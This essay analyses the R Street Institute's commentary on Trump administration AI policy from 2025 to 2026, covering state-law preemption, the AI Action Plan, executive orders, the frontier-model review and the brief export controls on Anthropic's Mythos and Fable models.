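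In April, Thierer (2025) had pointed out in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* that state bills on discrimination by AI defined terms such as "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" differently, and that many even differed in their definitions of AI. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating the underlying capabilities of frontier models, as California had tried to do in a bill that its governor vetoed in 2024.

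This argument is stronger than the figure Thierer cited most often, the more than 1,000 AI-related bills that lawmakers introduced in the first five months of 2025. Most bills never become law, and many of those that do are narrow. Georgetown Law found that 45 states had at least one AI law, most often dealing with AI-generated child sexual abuse material or intimate images. A single California law on frontier models could matter far more to developers than hundreds of such bills.

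His two precedents were also narrower than the moratorium because neither suspended state laws across a whole field of technology. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce. A 2004 law limited federal safety rules for passengers on commercial spaceflights but left launch licensing in place.

Senate Republicans tried to save the measure by revising it so that states that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to InnovationAus' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump mega-bill*. Duffy, in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, reports that the measure would still have effectively stopped states from enforcing many AI laws, including those on sexual and political deepfakes. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Senator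 Ted Cruz but abandoned it within a day. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the measure, even though Kratsios and Sacks had supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

In a comment excerpted in the R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*, Thierer blamed the ban's failure on Republican hostility to large technology companies. Blackburn gave a different reason, quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She said Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI-made imitations of people, while the states had passed them.

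Frazier and Thierer answered this kind of objection by arguing that in the 1990s Congress also preempted state rules without replacing them, and left existing law to deal with problems. That answer will satisfy someone who thinks existing law is adequate, but Blackburn did not think so. Thierer's original proposal would have troubled her more, because it would have held back new federal rules too.

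### Federal money and state rules

In the Action Plan, the White House returned to the idea of using federal money to influence state AI laws. It told OMB to work with agencies that award discretionary AI funding so that they "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit awards where a state's rules might make the funding less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation, and asked the Federal Communications Commission whether state AI laws obstructed the commission's work.

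Thierer supported the funding provision because it followed the approach Congress had considered, using federal spending to discourage "a patchwork of costly and confusing state AI regulations". He still wanted Congress to pass a moratorium or formal preemption, possibly in a bill that included some safety measures for frontier models.

His support is in tension with his 2023 warning that Biden's agencies could use grants and contracts to regulate AI indirectly. Biden might have used the money to add rules, while Trump wanted to use it to discourage them, but in both cases agencies would attach conditions that Congress had not written. In Trump's case, the Senate had just voted down a similar condition almost unanimously.

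The test was also vague. Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025) of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the provision "moratorium lite" in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* and complained that nobody had defined a "burdensome" state law. Georgetown Law made the same complaint, arguing that the vagueness left companies uncertain about future policy, and doubted that losing some federal money would change much in California. Trump took up the idea again in his December 2025 order on state AI laws.

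### Objections from both directions

In *Trump's AI Action Plan*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute criticized the plan from a free-market position close to R Street's. It liked the promise to remove red tape but saw industrial policy in the plan. It objected to federal AI infrastructure on government land, export subsidies and workforce planning, and said the country needed a "national pause" on such programs instead of an action plan. It also worried that the threat-sharing center Wong had praised could add to government surveillance.

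Thierer had listed government investment in AI among the plan's notable recommendations without objecting to it, a real omission for an institute committed to limited government. But the Competitive Enterprise Institute also missed a problem when it welcomed the effort to purge ideological bias from the AI that agencies buy, an effort Thierer recognized as regulation.

Branch and colleagues thought the White House was removing too much oversight. They criticized the faster environmental permits for data centers and the proposed "sandboxes", where companies could test AI with regulators' help, because the plan did not require companies to disclose harms. They also objected to a review of FTC investigations and orders to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

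The FTC review matters most for R Street's argument because Thierer's case against new AI laws depends on agencies enforcing existing ones. The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices is one of the remedies he names most often. Stopping only weak cases would not affect his argument, but if the review discouraged the FTC from pursuing AI companies in general, consumers would have less of the protection he told Congress they already had. He does not mention the review in his verdict on the plan.

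### What agencies had done by August 2026

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked each of the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record on 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. Most of the evidence was guidance, funding announcements and requests for information. "Complete" meant only that an agency had produced the document or program the plan called for.

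OSTP opened the promised review of federal regulations in September 2025. On open-source AI, a national program had given more than 600 research teams access to computing and other resources, but the government had not created the market in computing power that Wong had highlighted. The Commerce Department's testing center, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had published several evaluations of Chinese models.

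Energy regulators ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. This was close to what Thierer had wanted, but the Wilson Center found no evidence yet of shorter waits to connect. The administration had made no major change to Biden's controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. In June 2026, it briefly used an export control to limit foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

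The results were weaker on biosecurity. Wong had praised a proposal for companies that make synthetic DNA to share information about suspicious customers. More than a year later, the Wilson Center could not find such a system, though it acknowledged that some of the work might not be public.

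## R Street on the executive actions that accompanied and followed the plan

### The order against "woke AI"

On the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers the large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. Developers who sell them must follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and OMB had to write guidance on applying them. The order sets no conditions for companies that sell only to private customers.

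Spence Purnell and Thierer criticized the order in an R Street analysis. They thought neutrality was a worthy goal but doubted that officials could turn it into an enforceable rule. The order's key phrase, "top-down ideological bias", has no formal definition, so each administration could interpret it differently and target different speech. Developers would face what Purnell and Thierer called "a new minefield of speech-related concerns".

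Purnell and Thierer also criticized the Action Plan's related call for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. They pointed out that the terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework, and advised NIST to define its DEI terms before deciding whether to keep them.

Even so, they thought the order was unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment, because it does not directly regulate how companies build or use language models. A company that dislikes the principles can decline to sell to the government. This reasoning is weaker for a company that sells the same model to everyone, since changing the model for all users may cost less than maintaining a separate version for agencies. Purnell and Thierer came close to making this point when they wrote that the government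 seemed to be "forcing an ideological shift onto the industry".

Thierer had warned in 2023 that Biden's agencies could regulate AI through contracts, and he now made the same objection to Trump's order, though he gave it less weight. He and Purnell considered state laws against discrimination by algorithms a more serious problem, and much of the article is about them. Their main example is SB24-205, which Colorado's governor signed in May 2024 and which tries to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" through rules that apply before any harm occurs. A working group of legislators from more than 45 states had promoted similar bills. Purnell and Thierer traced these measures to the Biden White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and argued that the state measures would bind private developers directly, while Trump's order applied only to contractors.

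They were right about the reach of these laws. But calling them "DEI-inspired" does not settle whether software that unfairly rejects tenants or job applicants needs its own rules. Thierer argues elsewhere that civil rights law already covers such cases. He had also faulted Biden's order for lacking legislative approval, which Colorado's law had.

Purnell and Thierer wanted Congress to preempt such laws. In the meantime, they preferred the plan's provision on funding for states.

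### The October 2025 filing on federal rules

When OSTP asked which federal regulations were holding back AI, the R Street Institute (2025) replied on 27 October with a filing on energy, autonomous vehicles, cybersecurity and copyright. Most of the rules it wanted to change were older than Biden's order.

On energy, R Street repeated Thierer's requests from March and added detail. Power plants with a combined capacity of more than 2,600 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the grid, over twice the capacity of all existing American plants. R Street wanted a faster connection process for plants that would supply AI data centers. It also asked the federal energy regulator to override state and local policies that treated data centers worse than other large industrial customers, though it acknowledged that it usually favors leaving energy policy to the states.

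R Street applied its preference for regulating outcomes most concretely in the section on autonomous vehicles. Federal safety standards assume a human driver and require equipment such as steering wheels, brake pedals and mirrors. R Street proposed requiring a vehicle to show that it can drive safely, for instance by staying in its lane within set limits. Manufacturers can already obtain exemptions, but only for 2,500 vehicles a year. R Street wanted to raise the cap to at least 100,000 and give regulators six months to decide on each application.

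R Street asked Congress to create a separate legal category for self-driving trucks, in which the government would certify the driving system instead of licensing a driver. It was therefore willing to accept some advance approval for a technology that can kill people on the road, but wanted that approval to depend on performance.

On cybersecurity, R Street objected that FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for government use, takes 6 to 18 months to approve a product, while AI models may change weekly. It proposed approving routine, low-risk tools in 30 to 90 days. It also asked for legal protection for researchers who test AI security in good faith.

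Two of R Street's security requests fit awkwardly with its case against Biden. It wanted OMB to make vendors demonstrate AI-specific security practices, which would use federal purchasing to influence how companies develop AI. It also asked NIST to build on the July 2024 guidance for secure AI development that the agency had written in response to Biden's order. But R Street asked for flexibility in how vendors met the requirements, and it wanted the new NIST guidance to be voluntary.

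R Street called copyright "perhaps the most significant impediment" to AI development, citing more than 50 lawsuits against AI companies. It urged courts and agencies to reject the "market dilution" theory that AI-generated works harm authors by competing with theirs. R Street saw this as ordinary competition, like that brought by photography and sound recording. Authors can reply that the fair use statute requires courts to consider a use's effect on the market for the original work. The White House could not settle that dispute, and several of R Street's other requests needed an act of Congress.

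### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed the executive order "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, and the Secretary of Commerce to publish a list of the most onerous of these laws. States with burdensome AI laws could lose money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress had created to extend high-speed internet access. Trump also asked his technology advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave some room for state laws, including on child safety.

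In *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, the R Street Institute wrote that "President Trump is correct" and described the order as a short-term measure that could put "partial guardrails" on the states until Congress passed a national framework. It said states could still enforce general laws on consumer protection and civil rights.

R Street also warned federal agencies not to use the order to claim new regulatory powers "without clear statutory authorization from Congress". It thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration were already overregulating AI and autonomous systems. It also did not want the task force or the agencies to impose new obligations on states.

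The obvious objection to the order is that Trump, like Biden, was making AI policy without Congress. R Street justified the order partly by saying that Congress had "thus far failed to take action". Democrats had used the same argument to defend Biden's order at the March 2024 hearing, without persuading Thierer. The argument is weaker still for Trump's order, because the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws five months earlier.

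R Street's texts suggest the reply that the December order, like the one Thierer welcomed in January, tries to reduce regulation, whereas Biden's expanded it. Someone who wants AI developers to be free by default can consistently accept a president's help in removing rules while opposing his power to add them.

This works fairly well for the task force, because the Justice Department needs no new power to sue and judges decide whether a state law is valid. After the order, the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

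Trump threatened to withhold broadband money from states to influence how their legislators voted. That is harder to justify than telling federal agencies to regulate less, because state legislators, unlike agency officials, do not answer to him. The threat is also hard to reconcile with R Street's own warning against imposing new obligations on states, yet R Street described it without objection.

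The reply also changes what the original objection was about. Thierer told Congress in 2024 that Biden had exceeded his statutory authority, a complaint about who may decide. If R Street finds the December order acceptable because it leads to less regulation, it is judging the order mainly by its results.

### The June 2026 review of frontier models

By spring 2026 the administration was considering more oversight of AI. Anthropic had said its new model Mythos was too powerful for immediate public release, and Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett proposed an "FDA for AI" that would license the most capable models. The administration backed away from the idea. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump then canceled the signing of a milder order in late May, after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it.

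Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The order invited developers to give the government access to such models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the May draft. It also stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

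Opinions differed on how much the order would change. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "little appetite to regulate." Thierer was more alarmed. In comments that Lennett quotes, he called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex" and dismissed its "voluntarism" as a fiction. He feared that officials would use such an open-ended order to control other aspects of AI, including content.

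He had made much the same prediction about Biden's order. Trump's order formally demanded less, since Biden's had compelled companies to report. But Trump's order sought access to models before release, whereas Biden's had sought information about them. Because the test was classified, the public could not see what standard a model had to meet.

Some critics saw a double standard. In May, Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) described Trump's plans as a worse version of the oversight that venture capitalists had attacked under Biden. The charge does not apply to Thierer, who criticized both orders. Ruth Whittaker of the think tank Third Way (2026) objected to the method, saying that presidents had repeatedly built up and torn down the rules for frontier models "by the stroke of a pen", leaving developers unable to plan.

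Thierer also opposed the administration on government ownership of AI companies. Senior officials had reportedly discussed taking stakes in the companies or sharing their profits. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 8 June 2026), he treated these talks as a "soft" form of nationalization and rejected them along with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the largest AI companies. He argued that officials with a stake in the industry would end up choosing which firms and technologies to support. He preferred broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation.

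### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, his administration required a license for two models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could no longer let foreign nationals use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against its most advanced hacking abilities. The ban applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

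Mark Dalton responded two days later in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco: A Bad Idea Applied Badly* (2026). His practical argument is that officials can track a weapon or a machine by its serial number and inspect where it is stored, but a cloud service has no shipment to follow. Users sign up with an email address and can disguise their location. The directive did not stop an American from passing a model's answers to someone abroad.

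Dalton also questioned the reason for the ban. The government acted after an outside party reported a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, which is ordinary defensive work. The same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. This is his best evidence, because a real concern about the technique should have applied to both companies.

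Dalton's legal argument is less useful. He explains why rules on arms exports and bank customers do not fit a commercial AI service, but Commerce had not relied on those rules. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, Commerce cited the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. The essay questions the choice of the second, since the ban covered foreigners from every country and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use.

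Dalton also goes too far when he says that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. American export rules cover information as well as goods. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, they arguably extend to some of the text that AI models generate, but it is much less certain that using a model remotely counts as an export.

Thierer was just as critical. In *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* (2026), a newsletter post published outside R Street, he and Neil Chilson compared the ban to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without saying why. They had little sympathy for Anthropic, which they accused of stirring up panic about AI and suspected might welcome the precedent for licensing. But they thought unexplained bans would make every company slower to release new models. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown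 fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reproduces part of this argument from a newspaper report.

In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), an excerpt from Politico, Thierer linked the ban to the June order. He now considered the review of frontier models "not voluntary at all", since a company that declined to cooperate had seen what the government could do. He also suspected the administration of singling out Anthropic for political reasons.

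R Street's writers made all the same objections to Trump's executive actions that they had made to Biden's order in 2023, and with better cause. Biden's order took no product off the market, whereas Trump's Commerce Department was the first to demand one of the "permission slips" that Thierer had feared.

The episode also led Thierer to ask more of Congress. He and Chilson called for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. Two years after he first proposed a moratorium, he saw a law on frontier models as protection against arbitrary decisions by the president.

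Ed Tarnowski argued for wider access on security grounds in the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (25 June 2026), saying that banks, hospitals and utilities need the best tools to find software flaws before attackers do. He criticized Anthropic's own gradual release of Mythos and the government's ban. He cited a test by the security company Aisle in which all eight small, cheap models detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. But Aisle had given those models the relevant code. Finding a flaw in an entire operating system is harder, so the test does not show that the small models could replace Mythos.

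Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The review of frontier models continued, but in mid-October the government had still not published the framework for it, and outsiders could not tell which models the review covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

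### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Thierer predicted in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (4 November 2026) that they would spend more time investigating the administration than passing a comprehensive AI law. He expected states to fill the gap with more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and new rules on robots. He also expected local governments to put more conditions on data centers. He thought that small developers would suffer most and that open-source AI was at risk. His entry on AI governance does not mention the June review or the export controls.

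His colleague Nicholas Thielman did criticize Trump's use of executive power, in a related field. Citing national security, the Federal Communications Commission had blocked sales of new foreign-made home routers unless they received "conditional approval". Thielman thought such bans were costly and had little to do with security. He supported a bill that would make the commission explain the threat to Congress before banning more equipment, and would let Congress review bans on whole classes of products.

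Thierer's forecast also affects R Street's case for the December 2025 order, which it had welcomed as a stopgap until Congress acted. If the new Congress passes no AI law, the order could remain in force until Trump leaves office in January 2029, and his successor could then revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.
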